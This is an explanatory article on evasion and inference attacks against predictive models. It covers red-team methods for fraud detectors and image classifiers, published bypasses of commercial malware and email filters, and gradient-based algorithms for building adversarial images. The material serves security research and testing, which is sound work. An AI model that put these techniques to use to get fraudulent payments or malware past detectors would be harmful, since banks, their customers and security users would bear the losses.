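# Evasion and inference attacks on predictive models: what red teams find in fraud detectors and image classifiers

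## Predictive models and the ways they are attacked

A predictive model is a machine-learning model that takes an input and returns a label, a score or a number. A bank's fraud detector takes the details of a card payment and estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns the name of an object. In March 2025, most industrial applications of AI still used predictive models rather than generative ones, which produce text or images, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of attacks.

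Many predictive models are used to decide whether a person gets something they want, such as a refund or entry to a building, and some people will try to get past them. Owners bring in red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Red teams mostly report two sorts of weakness in predictive models. In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that the trained model misclassifies it, for example so that a fraudulent payment goes through as an ordinary one. In an inference attack, the attacker uses the model's outputs to work out something hidden, such as whether a certain patient's record was in the training data or how the model itself works.

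### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier usually reaches its decision in two steps. It computes a score, then compares the score with a threshold. In the simplest case, a linear model, the score is a weighted sum:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, a measured property of the input such as the amount of a payment or the presence of a word in an email. Each w is the weight of that feature, and b is a constant. A learning algorithm sets the weights from past examples whose labels are known. In naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the early 2000s, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word that is more common in legitimate mail therefore has a negative weight and lowers the score. Neural networks compute their scores in a much more complicated way, and an image classifier with many possible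 labels computes one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. Their decisions still depend on these scores, so an attacker who can change the scores enough can change the decision.

The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave their spam filter one point for each correct decision, and deducted one point for each spam message it let through and ten for each legitimate message it blocked. Under this scoring, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1. They then raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate message to 1,000 points, which raised the required odds to about 500 to 1. The filter now missed 165 of the 481 spam messages in the test collection, up from 94, but blocked one legitimate message instead of two.

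Three measures describe this trade-off, and a fraud detector shows why one is not enough. *Recall* is the share of fraudulent transactions that the model flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate transactions that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent. Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions, 0.17% of which are fraudulent, and its model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

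| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,530 | 170 | 1,700 |
| Legitimate | 9,983 | 988,317 | 998,300 |
| Total | 11,513 | 988,487 | 1,000,000 |

The model catches 1,530 frauds but also raises 9,983 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alerts that are actual fraud, is only about 13%. Precision is this low because fraud is rare. If half of all transactions were fraudulent, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 99%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless here, because a model that never flagged anything would be right 99.83% of the time, compared with 98.98% for this model.

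The same arithmetic limits what an owner can do about evasion. If attackers keep their transactions' scores just below the fraud threshold, the bank can lower it. But each percentage point added to the false positive rate produces nearly 10,000 more false alarms per million transactions, and the bank has to review those transactions or decline them.

### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

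A *threat model* is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and a claim that a model is secure means little without one. The NIST catalogue offers a standard vocabulary for describing threat models. For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues first separate the training stage, in which the model learns, from the deployment stage, in which it makes predictions on new inputs. In poisoning, the attacker targets the training stage by corrupting the training data or the model itself. The attacks described below target finished models instead.

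Vassilev and colleagues then sort attacks by goal. An *integrity violation* makes the model produce the prediction the attacker wants, and evasion is the way to do this at deployment. A *privacy compromise* leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. An *availability breakdown* keeps other users from getting timely answers; attackers can cause one at deployment with inputs that increase the model's computing time or energy use. "Privacy" is broader here than in ordinary speech because it covers the theft of a company's model as well as the exposure of a person's records. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the theft would be classed under "confidentiality" in traditional computer security, but they keep their field's usage.

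The catalogue lists six capabilities:

- *Training data control*: the attacker adds or changes some of the records from which the model learns.
- *Label limit*: the attacker can add training records but cannot choose their labels. (This is really a restriction, though it appears in the list with the rest.)
- *Model control*: the attacker changes the model's parameters, for example to plant a hidden trigger.
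- *Source code control*: the attacker changes the code of the learning algorithm or of a library that it uses.
- *Testing data control*: the attacker changes inputs that the deployed model receives.
- *Query access*: the attacker sends inputs to the model and reads its predictions, which may be bare labels or may include confidence scores.

The attacks that matter for a finished model are evasion and inference. For evasion, an attacker must control the testing data. Most inference attacks require only query access, which anyone may have if the owner sells predictions as an online service.

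Attackers differ in how much they know about the system they attack. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about it: the training data, the model's architecture, its settings and, in the versions researchers usually test, its parameters. Few real attackers know this much, and Vassilev and colleagues call the assumption very strong. Researchers make it anyway because it lets them test a model, and any defence added to it, against the worst case. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about how the model was built and can at most query it. A *gray-box* attacker has partial knowledge. They may know the architecture but not the parameters, or they may have data similar to the training data and know which features the model computes from a raw input. Knowing the features matters a good deal in finance and health care, where models seldom take the raw input directly.

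Attackers know more about a black-box model than the term suggests. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, point out that an attacker always knows what task the model performs, and so has a fair idea of what kind of data it was trained on. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes to an input could affect the model's features. Their example is a malware detector that watches what a program does when it runs. Adding code that never runs will not affect this detector, so an attacker who doesn't know what kind of features it uses may waste every query. Image classifiers don't present this problem, because everyone knows the features are the pixels. This is one reason to be careful about applying black-box results from image classifiers to fraud models.

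### Two meanings of "inference attack"

Engineers call running a trained model "inference", so some authors, including the European standards body ETSI, use "inference attack" for any attack made at prediction time. The chapter on inference attacks in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* covers evasion and model stealing, and ETSI's summary of an earlier edition adds data extraction. In both documents, ETSI contrasts these attacks with attacks on training.

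In the narrower sense, which comes from the everyday meaning of "infer", an inference attack works out hidden information from what a model returns. *ML-Doctor* (2021) compares four such attacks on image models: membership inference (deciding whether a given record was in the training data), model inversion (recovering what training inputs looked like), attribute inference (deducing a sensitive trait that the model was not built to predict) and model stealing. These largely match the attacks that NIST files under privacy compromise.

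Model stealing counts as an inference attack under either meaning, but evasion counts only under the broad one. From here on, "inference attack" has the narrow meaning. It is worth checking which meaning other writers intend, because a red team that reports "a successful inference attack" on a fraud detector may have got a fraudulent payment approved or may have learned something about the bank's customers, and the bank would respond quite differently in each case.

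### How evasion research began

Biggio and Roli trace the study of evasion to work on spam in 2004. They reject the date given in many accounts, around 2014, when researchers discovered that tiny changes to a picture can fool a neural network.

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Each change to a message has a cost to the spammer, who stops when the changes cost more than a delivered message is worth. In one experiment, the spammer had complete knowledge of the filter and could add up to 20 words to each message. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounted for the spammer's best strategy. It missed only 93, but they built it with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and options, which no designer of a real filter would have. They expected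 similar arms races in other areas, including fraud detection.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, argued that spammers don't have perfect knowledge of filters, and asked what an attacker could achieve with queries alone. They proved that for linear models with continuous features, an attacker can get as close as desired to the change that escapes detection with the least loss to the attacker, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also noted that a credit card thief faces the same trade-off as a spammer, because skipping certain purchases makes detection less likely but also makes the theft less rewarding.

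*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion study by Lowd and Meek, measures how much test queries help an attacker. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then padded spam with words typical of legitimate mail. Without any feedback from the filter, a well-chosen list of 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either one. With test queries, 30 words were enough. Words picked at random from a dictionary made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had been adding random words to their mail for some time.

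All of these filters were linear, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files had worked on only 0.025% of the files, and they credited the model's nonlinearity. As Biggio and Roli explain, the attack suited linear models and was too crude for this one. Its low success rate was therefore very little evidence that the detector would resist a stronger attack.

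A stronger attack soon followed from Biggio, Corona and colleagues, who included Šrndić and Laskov. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013) describes how they computed the direction in which a model's score falls fastest and moved the input that way, step by step. They kept lowering the score past the threshold, as far as a fixed limit on changes allowed, because an owner can undo a narrow escape by adjusting the threshold slightly. Against a linear PDF malware detector with a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious file was almost always enough. Nonlinear detectors were harder to evade. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their scores were nearly flat across large regions, which left the attack no slope to follow, but that advantage shrank when the attack also made files resemble legitimate ones.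 An attacker who couldn't inspect the detector directly did only slightly worse after training a substitute model on 100 files that the detector had labelled.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached much the same technique while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label, and found that it was almost imperceptible. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the networks classified about half of them correctly. The errors therefore came from the direction of the change, not its size. Szegedy and colleagues named the altered pictures "adversarial examples" and found that many of them also fooled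 networks trained on different data.

The name stuck, and researchers kept looking for the smallest possible change. Biggio and Roli consider this a mistake in security testing. Minimal changes are useful for testing how sensitive a model is, but a spammer or a card thief has no reason to keep changes small, and will change as much as they can without ruining the message or the theft.

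## How a red team tests a predictive model and what it reports

Besides running attacks, a red team has to agree with the model's owner on what would count as a success, and then show that a real attacker could achieve it. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, explain how Google separates red teaming from ordinary adversarial testing. In adversarial testing, engineers look for inputs that break individual parts of a system. A red team plays an attacker with a specific goal in a specific scenario, and attacks the system from end to end.

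### The steps of an engagement

An engagement starts with the threat model. For a fraud detector, the attacker might be a thief with stolen card details who wants purchases approved, learns only whether each payment goes through, and loses the card after a few refusals. The limit on refusals rules out many published attacks. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a questionnaire study of how companies use AI, concluded that research on black-box evasion and model stealing assumes more queries than is practical.

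The team then needs at least query access to the model. Dreadnode's *Traditional ML Red Teaming*, the manual for a commercial testing product, asks the user for little more than the model's web address, input format and number of possible labels. The amount of information in each reply makes a big difference. *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2021 talk by Pearce, who led a red team at Microsoft, and Severi, ranks a bare label as good for the attacker, a label with its score as better, and scores for several labels as best. With scores, the attacker can see whether a change is moving the input in the right direction. Some owners also hand over the model itself so that the team can test the worst case.

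Next, the team chooses its starting inputs. For evasion, these should be real inputs that the model gets right, such as fraudulent payments that it already flags. Including frauds that the model already misses would inflate the attack's success rate. For membership inference, the team needs records that were in the training data and similar ones that were not. Dreadnode recommends a few hundred of each for its more elaborate attacks, because smaller sets give noisy results. Usually only the model's owner can supply such records, so this test measures how much the model leaks rather than simulating an outsider's attack. To copy a model, the team needs only a pool of unlabelled inputs to send it.

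Pearce and Severi would copy the model in every engagement, because a team with a local copy can test evasive inputs without sending them to the target. Software for the standard attacks is easy to get. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is an open-source library of attacks and defences, and Counterfit, a Microsoft program, runs attacks from several such libraries against a chosen model. Dreadnode wrote its own versions of 25 published attacks, 11 of them for evasion, and its software records the queries and replies so the model's owner can follow an attack step by step. The team still has to choose the settings, which Pearce and Severi call "make-or-break" for evasion, so a failed attack may mean only that the team chose them badly.

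The team then checks whether anyone could produce the altered input in practice, which software can't determine alone. Dreadnode's image attacks change a list of pixel values, not an image file. Pearce and Severi describe how saving the altered picture as a JPEG can then ruin the attack through compression. The problem is harder with fraud models, because a thief can choose the amount of a purchase but can't change what the cardholder bought last month. If an altered record would require a different purchase history, it doesn't count as a finding, however reliably the model misclassifies it.

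The severity of an attack depends on what the owner uses the model for. Fabian and Crisp say that the impact of an adversarial example can be anything from negligible to critical. In one of their examples, an attacker alters a photo of themselves so that a website mistakes them for a celebrity and adds them to its gallery, which does little harm. The same trick would be serious if the classifier controlled entry to a building. They also warn that an attack that looks harmless against an isolated model can be catastrophic when the model is part of a larger product. An attack that looks serious against the isolated model can also do little harm in the product, for example when a bank's staff review every large payment whatever the model's score. Automatic ratings are a poor guide to what the owner should fix first. Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming*, an overview of the same product, shows a run of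 copying and membership attacks on one classifier that produced eight findings, all rated high.

Finally, the team reports its findings. For each one, the team should describe the access it had, the original and altered inputs, the measured result and the likely harm, in enough detail for the owner to repeat the attack after changing the model. Many teams also label each finding with the matching entry in a public catalogue of attacks, which makes reports from different teams easier to compare.

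### Measuring a finding

Each type of finding needs its own measures.

| Finding | What the team measures |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Attack success rate, size of the change, number of queries |
| Membership inference | True positive rate at a low false positive rate, often 1% |
| Copying the model | Agreement between copy and target on new inputs, number of queries |

The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which the attack achieves its goal. It means little without the size of the change, because an attacker who may change everything can replace a fraudulent payment with an honest one. Testers commonly measure size in three ways. L0 is the number of features changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. If an attacker changes one feature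 by 3 and another by 4, L0 is 2, L2 is 5 and L∞ is 4. All three make sense for pixels, but a payment record mixes dollars, days and counts, so L2 and L∞, unlike L0, depend on how the tester scales the features.

For membership inference, the true positive rate is the attack's recall, the share of training records it correctly flags. Suppose a team tests 1,000 training records and 1,000 other records, and the attack flags 100 of the training records and 10 of the others. Its overall accuracy is 54.5%, barely better than guessing. But 100 of the 110 flagged records were in the training data, and if the model was trained on patients with a certain disease, the attacker has learned sensitive medical information about those patients. This success is clear from the true positive rate of 10% at a false positive rate of 1%, but not from the overall accuracy.

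Agreement between a copy and its target can also overstate how useful the copy is. The fraud detector in the earlier example flagged 11,513 of 1,000,000 transactions. A copy that never flagged anything would agree with it 98.8% of the time and be useless to a thief. Teams should therefore report agreement separately for each label, as Dreadnode's software does. That software also treats a copy as useful once overall agreement reaches 50%, a low threshold for a model with two labels because random guessing would reach it.

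### Published tests

Red-team reports on fraud detectors rarely become public. HiddenLayer (2024), a company that sells AI security services, described one engagement in a short case study. The client, an unnamed financial services company, had over 50 million users and more than 5 billion transactions a year. The red team looked for features that an attacker could influence and that would push the model's decision towards "legitimate". It then tried to change the decision from "fraud" to "legitimate" by altering as few features as possible.

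Changing as few features as possible is a more sensible goal for fraud than making the smallest possible change is for images, because the criminal has to control every feature that changes. But some features are harder to change than others, which a simple count doesn't reflect. The client received a prioritized list of exploits. HiddenLayer did not publish how often the attacks succeeded, how many features they had to change, or whether anyone checked that a criminal could make those changes. The case study is a vendor's account of its own work and promotes HiddenLayer's monitoring product. It is good evidence that companies commission such tests, but very weak evidence of how easy the client's models were to fool.

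MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit still updates, gives more detail about methods. It includes "exercises", which are tests by researchers and red teams. The exercises described here do not involve payment fraud, but most of the models were similarly built to detect something malicious that its maker wanted to hide.

In two cases from 2019, outside researchers got past commercial security products that revealed their own scores. In one, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber tested Cylance's malware detector. The researchers had the software and had read Cylance's patents and public talks. They turned on detailed logging to see how the detector scored files and discovered a second model that could overrule the main one by judging a file safe. They then added text strings from a known harmless program to malicious files. According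 to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public security notice, lists versions from before July 21, 2019 as vulnerable.

The other product was Proofpoint's email filter. Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that it left its scores in the headers of emails it processed. They sent many emails through it, trained a copy on the emails and their scores, and used the copy to learn which words raised or lowered a score. They then wrote malicious emails that got good scores from the real filter and passed. MITRE gives no success rate. The attack resembles the one Lowd and Meek tried on spam filters in 2005, except that the Silent Break researchers could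 work mostly on their copy.

In one of two exercises in 2020, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks set out to evade a detector of the web traffic between malware and the people who control it. They built a model from a published design, trained it on data similar to the company's own, and adjusted malicious samples until the model failed to detect them. This model performed about as well as the company's production model, but MITRE's summary does not report that the samples also evaded the production model.

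The second exercise concerned botnets, networks of hijacked computers that often find their controllers through web addresses generated by an algorithm. The researchers used about 50 million such addresses, from 64 botnet families, to test a publicly available neural network that detects them. It detected more than 70% of a family's addresses in only 16 families. After the researchers inserted a single string into each address, the detection rate for all 16 fell below 25%. The attack worked, but the detector had done badly on the other 48 families even before the attack, a larger problem that a report giving only the drop in detection would have left out.

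Microsoft's red teams tested two of the company's own systems in 2020. In the first test, the team logged in to the network of an internal Azure cloud service with a valid account, then found and took the model file and the training data. With full knowledge of the model, it made adversarial examples offline that also worked on the live service. In the second test, the team targeted a new product for running AI on local devices. It identified the public model behind the product, studied its responses, and set up an automated system that kept altering an image until the product misclassified it. People could not see the changes. MITRE gives no success rates for either test.

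In the Cylance, Proofpoint and Azure cases, the attackers learned about the model through ordinary security gaps, such as an overly detailed log or an account with too much access. This fits Fabian and Crisp's expectation that most attacks on real AI systems will be routine cyber threats. It also makes the white-box assumption seem less artificial, since an intruder who can copy the model file has white-box access. Partial knowledge can be enough. In 2021 a team at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own malware models knowing only which features it used, and most of the modified files escaped detection.

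### How common the weaknesses are

Nobody knows what share of deployed predictive models would fail such a test. Companies keep most results private. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who test language models, notes that red teaming in industry often takes place in confidential settings, and a bank has even more reason to keep weaknesses in its fraud detector secret. Most published tests are successful attacks, since a failed attack makes a less interesting conference talk. There is also no count of the models that red teams have tested, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the published successes.

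Surveys of practitioners provide only a little of this information. The newest academic survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), had 12 respondents, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. With so few people, its results are hardly more than anecdotes. Respondents with a background in security tended to worry more about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning itself made no clear difference. Four of the eight respondents who had worked with neural networks saw potential security problems in the networks commonly used for images.

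Security vendors run larger surveys. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports a SandboxAQ survey in which only 28% of organisations had carried out a full AI-specific security assessment. IT Brief New Zealand reports a HackerOne survey in which two-thirds of respondents said they formally tested at least 61% of their AI systems, and 84% had seen an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year. The results probably differ because a full assessment is a much higher standard than formal testing. Both vendors benefit commercially when companies worry about AI security, and both asked about AI in general, so readers can learn almost nothing from the figures about fraud detectors or image classifiers.

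The most informative survey is an older one, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), which asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but when asked what had happened, only five described an attack on machine learning. The others described conventional security problems, such as data breaches, or gave too little detail to classify. Three of the five described evasion. One mentioned users who spammed a system to improve their job searches, and the other two mentioned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but doubted the errors were deliberate.

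These answers don't show that evasion is rare. Only about seven of the 139 respondents worked in finance or insurance. A fraud that evades a detector looks like a normal payment until a customer complains, so the people who run the model may never hear of it. Some respondents also had good reasons not to worry about evasion, but those reasons would not apply to a bank. The most common reason for calling evasion irrelevant was that attackers could not reach the model's input data, whereas anyone with a payment card can send inputs to a fraud detector.

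*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the earliest of these studies, covered 28 organisations, 22 of them in fields such as finance, health care and government. At each one, the researchers interviewed a machine-learning developer and a person responsible for security. According to Kakkad and colleagues' summary, most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. Kumar and colleagues caution that their sample may not represent industry as a whole.

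### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. It lists adversarial examples, poisoning and attacks on confidentiality among the threats that technical safeguards must address where appropriate. It does not require a red-team exercise or set a maximum attack success rate.

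Article 15 was due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Even then, Article 15 may not apply to many fraud detectors. The Act's 2024 list of high-risk uses includes models that judge people's creditworthiness but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Article 15 could therefore require a bank to protect its credit model against evasion but not its fraud model.

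US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk on April 17, 2026. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, but *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak, says it applies to other AI models, which would include most machine-learning fraud detectors. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin announcing the change, says the guidance will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance asks banks to validate their models, monitor them and compare their predictions with actual outcomes. The bulletin does not mention red teams or adversarial testing. It says the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that regulators will not criticize a bank for failing to comply. The regulators plan to ask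 for public comment on banks' use of AI.

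## Adversarial images made with full access to the model

An attacker with white-box access to an image classifier can calculate how each pixel affects the model's output, then use optimisation to find an adversarial image. These optimisation methods also help attackers with less access, because an image made to fool one model often fools another.

### The attacker's problem

Suppose a classifier f correctly gives an image x the label y. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

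maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Training reduces the loss, and the attacker tries to increase it. L is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when p is 90% and 4.6 when p is 1%. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change that the test allows. The result must also be a valid image, so every pixel value must stay within the valid range. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label runs a *targeted* attack, which minimises the loss for that label instead.

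The three measures of size, L∞, L2 and L0, restrict the attacker in different ways. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, the most common test on CIFAR-10, the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers, but each by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Changing every number by the maximum produces an L2 distance of 1.74. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could make that same change, or could move three of the numbers from one extreme to the other and leave the rest alone. An L0 budget limits only how many pixels change, so the attacker can give a few pixels any colour.

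None of these measures matches human vision very well. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a person but can be a large change under all three. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used all three because earlier work had used them, and left the search for a better measure to others.

The standard result of a test is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within the budget. Testers can't check every possible change, so they run strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed.

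### Why many tiny changes add up

It seems odd that a 3% change to each pixel could matter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it with a linear model. A change δ shifts such a model's score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker gets the largest increase by moving every input by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every term then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

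ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε × (average size of a weight) × (number of inputs)

With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 0.96, although each input contributes only about 0.0003. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, a shift of 0.96 divides the odds by 2.6. A probability of 70% for the right answer then falls to 47%, which changes the model's decision.

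Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, and all the weights are about equally large, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is only 0.017. This is why the networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested tolerated heavy noise but not tiny, well-chosen changes. The attacker's advantage also grows with the size of the image, because the L∞ limit on each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are.

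### The main algorithms

Neural networks are not linear, but an attacker can treat one as linear close to a given image. The *gradient* of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. Software computes it with backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust a network's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' *fast gradient sign method* takes a single step of size ε in the direction that the gradient gives for each value:

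x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

For a linear model with two classes, no other change within the L∞ budget does more damage than this one. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The method also worked on neural networks, and it was fast because it needed only one gradient per image. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection usually tested with 1,000 classes, error rates were 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 steps out of 255, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Making the budget 16 times as large hardly raised the error rate, probably because the gradient describes the loss only near the original image and one long step overshoots.

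*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) replaces the long step with many short ones:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient and move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any value has moved too far from the original, or outside the valid range, bring it back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat from step 2 with a new gradient, often between 10 and 100 times.

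Taking many short steps instead of one makes a large difference when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner compared the two approaches on ImageNet, with a random wrong label as the target and no limit on the change to the image. The one-step method reached the target for 2% of images, and an early many-step version did so for 99%. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who made PGD the standard test, ran it from many random starting points. The runs ended in similar maxima, according to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), and Madry and colleagues concluded that PGD was the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone.

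However, any such attack needs a usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner studied defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They found that distillation made the network's *logits*, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, roughly a hundred times larger. The probabilities then came so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. As a result, the attacks could no longer find the adversarial images that still existed.

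Carlini and Wagner therefore worked with the logits directly. Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a target label t, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

where g is the amount by which the highest logit among the other labels exceeds the logit for t, and is zero once t is in the lead. The constant c sets how much weight the attack puts on reaching the label and how much on keeping the change small. The attack searches for the smallest c that works. To keep pixels valid without clipping them, it rewrites each one as a function that can't leave the range from 0 to 1. Finally, it rounds the pixels to whole steps, since a real image file can't store anything finer.

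They chose g after comparing seven formulas. Cross-entropy, which most earlier attacks had used, did worst. The finished attack succeeded on every network they tried, distilled or undefended. They built a separate version for each measure, and the table gives the average change each version needed on undefended networks when the target was a random wrong label.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
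| L0 | 13 of 1,024 pixels | 410 of 89,401 pixels |
| L2 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L∞ | 0.013 (about 3 steps of 255) | 0.006 (about 1.5 steps) |

An attack that finds the smallest change is slower than PGD, and this one is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks. But one run shows roughly how much each image can change before the model misclassifies it, so the tester can estimate robust accuracy at any budget.

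By 2020, researchers had proposed many defences and tested them mainly with PGD, but others soon broke them. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed the tests. PGD uses a fixed step size that the tester has to choose, and a poor choice makes a model look robust. Croce and Hein's attack, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or the best result has stopped improving.

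They also replaced cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It takes the gap between the correct label's logit and the highest other logit, divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and reverses the sign. For logits of 10, 8 and 2, with the first label correct, the result is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.25, but raises the probability of the correct label from 88% to a number that the computer rounds to 100%. On 43 defended models, switching from the best setting of ordinary PGD to Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered average robust accuracy only from 54.8% to 54.0%. Adding the new loss lowered it to 48.5%, so most of the improvement came from the loss.

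*AutoAttack* combines four attacks: Auto-PGD with two different losses, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so still works when gradients are misleading. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran the combination on more than 50 models from 35 papers, with the same settings throughout. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They proposed the combination as a minimum test for new defences.

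AutoAttack is still the usual standard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it the attack researchers widely consider most reliable. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a study of fast ways to train robust models, two of its component attacks, FAB and Square Attack, succeeded on no images that a third, Auto-PGD, had failed on. This is expected when a model's gradients are informative. AutoAttack includes FAB and Square Attack for models with uninformative gradients.

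### How undefended models do

Undefended classifiers fail these tests almost completely. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 100 steps of targeted PGD. It classified 94.1% of unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 66.5% with a budget of 1/255, which lets each colour value change by one level, to 3.7% at 3/255, and to 0.7% at 8/255. Salvatore and colleagues report similar results for a WideResNet-28-10, another standard network, whose accuracy fell from 94.78% on unaltered images to 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is more than twice what an attacker needs to defeat an undefended model, so it is mainly useful for comparing defended ones.

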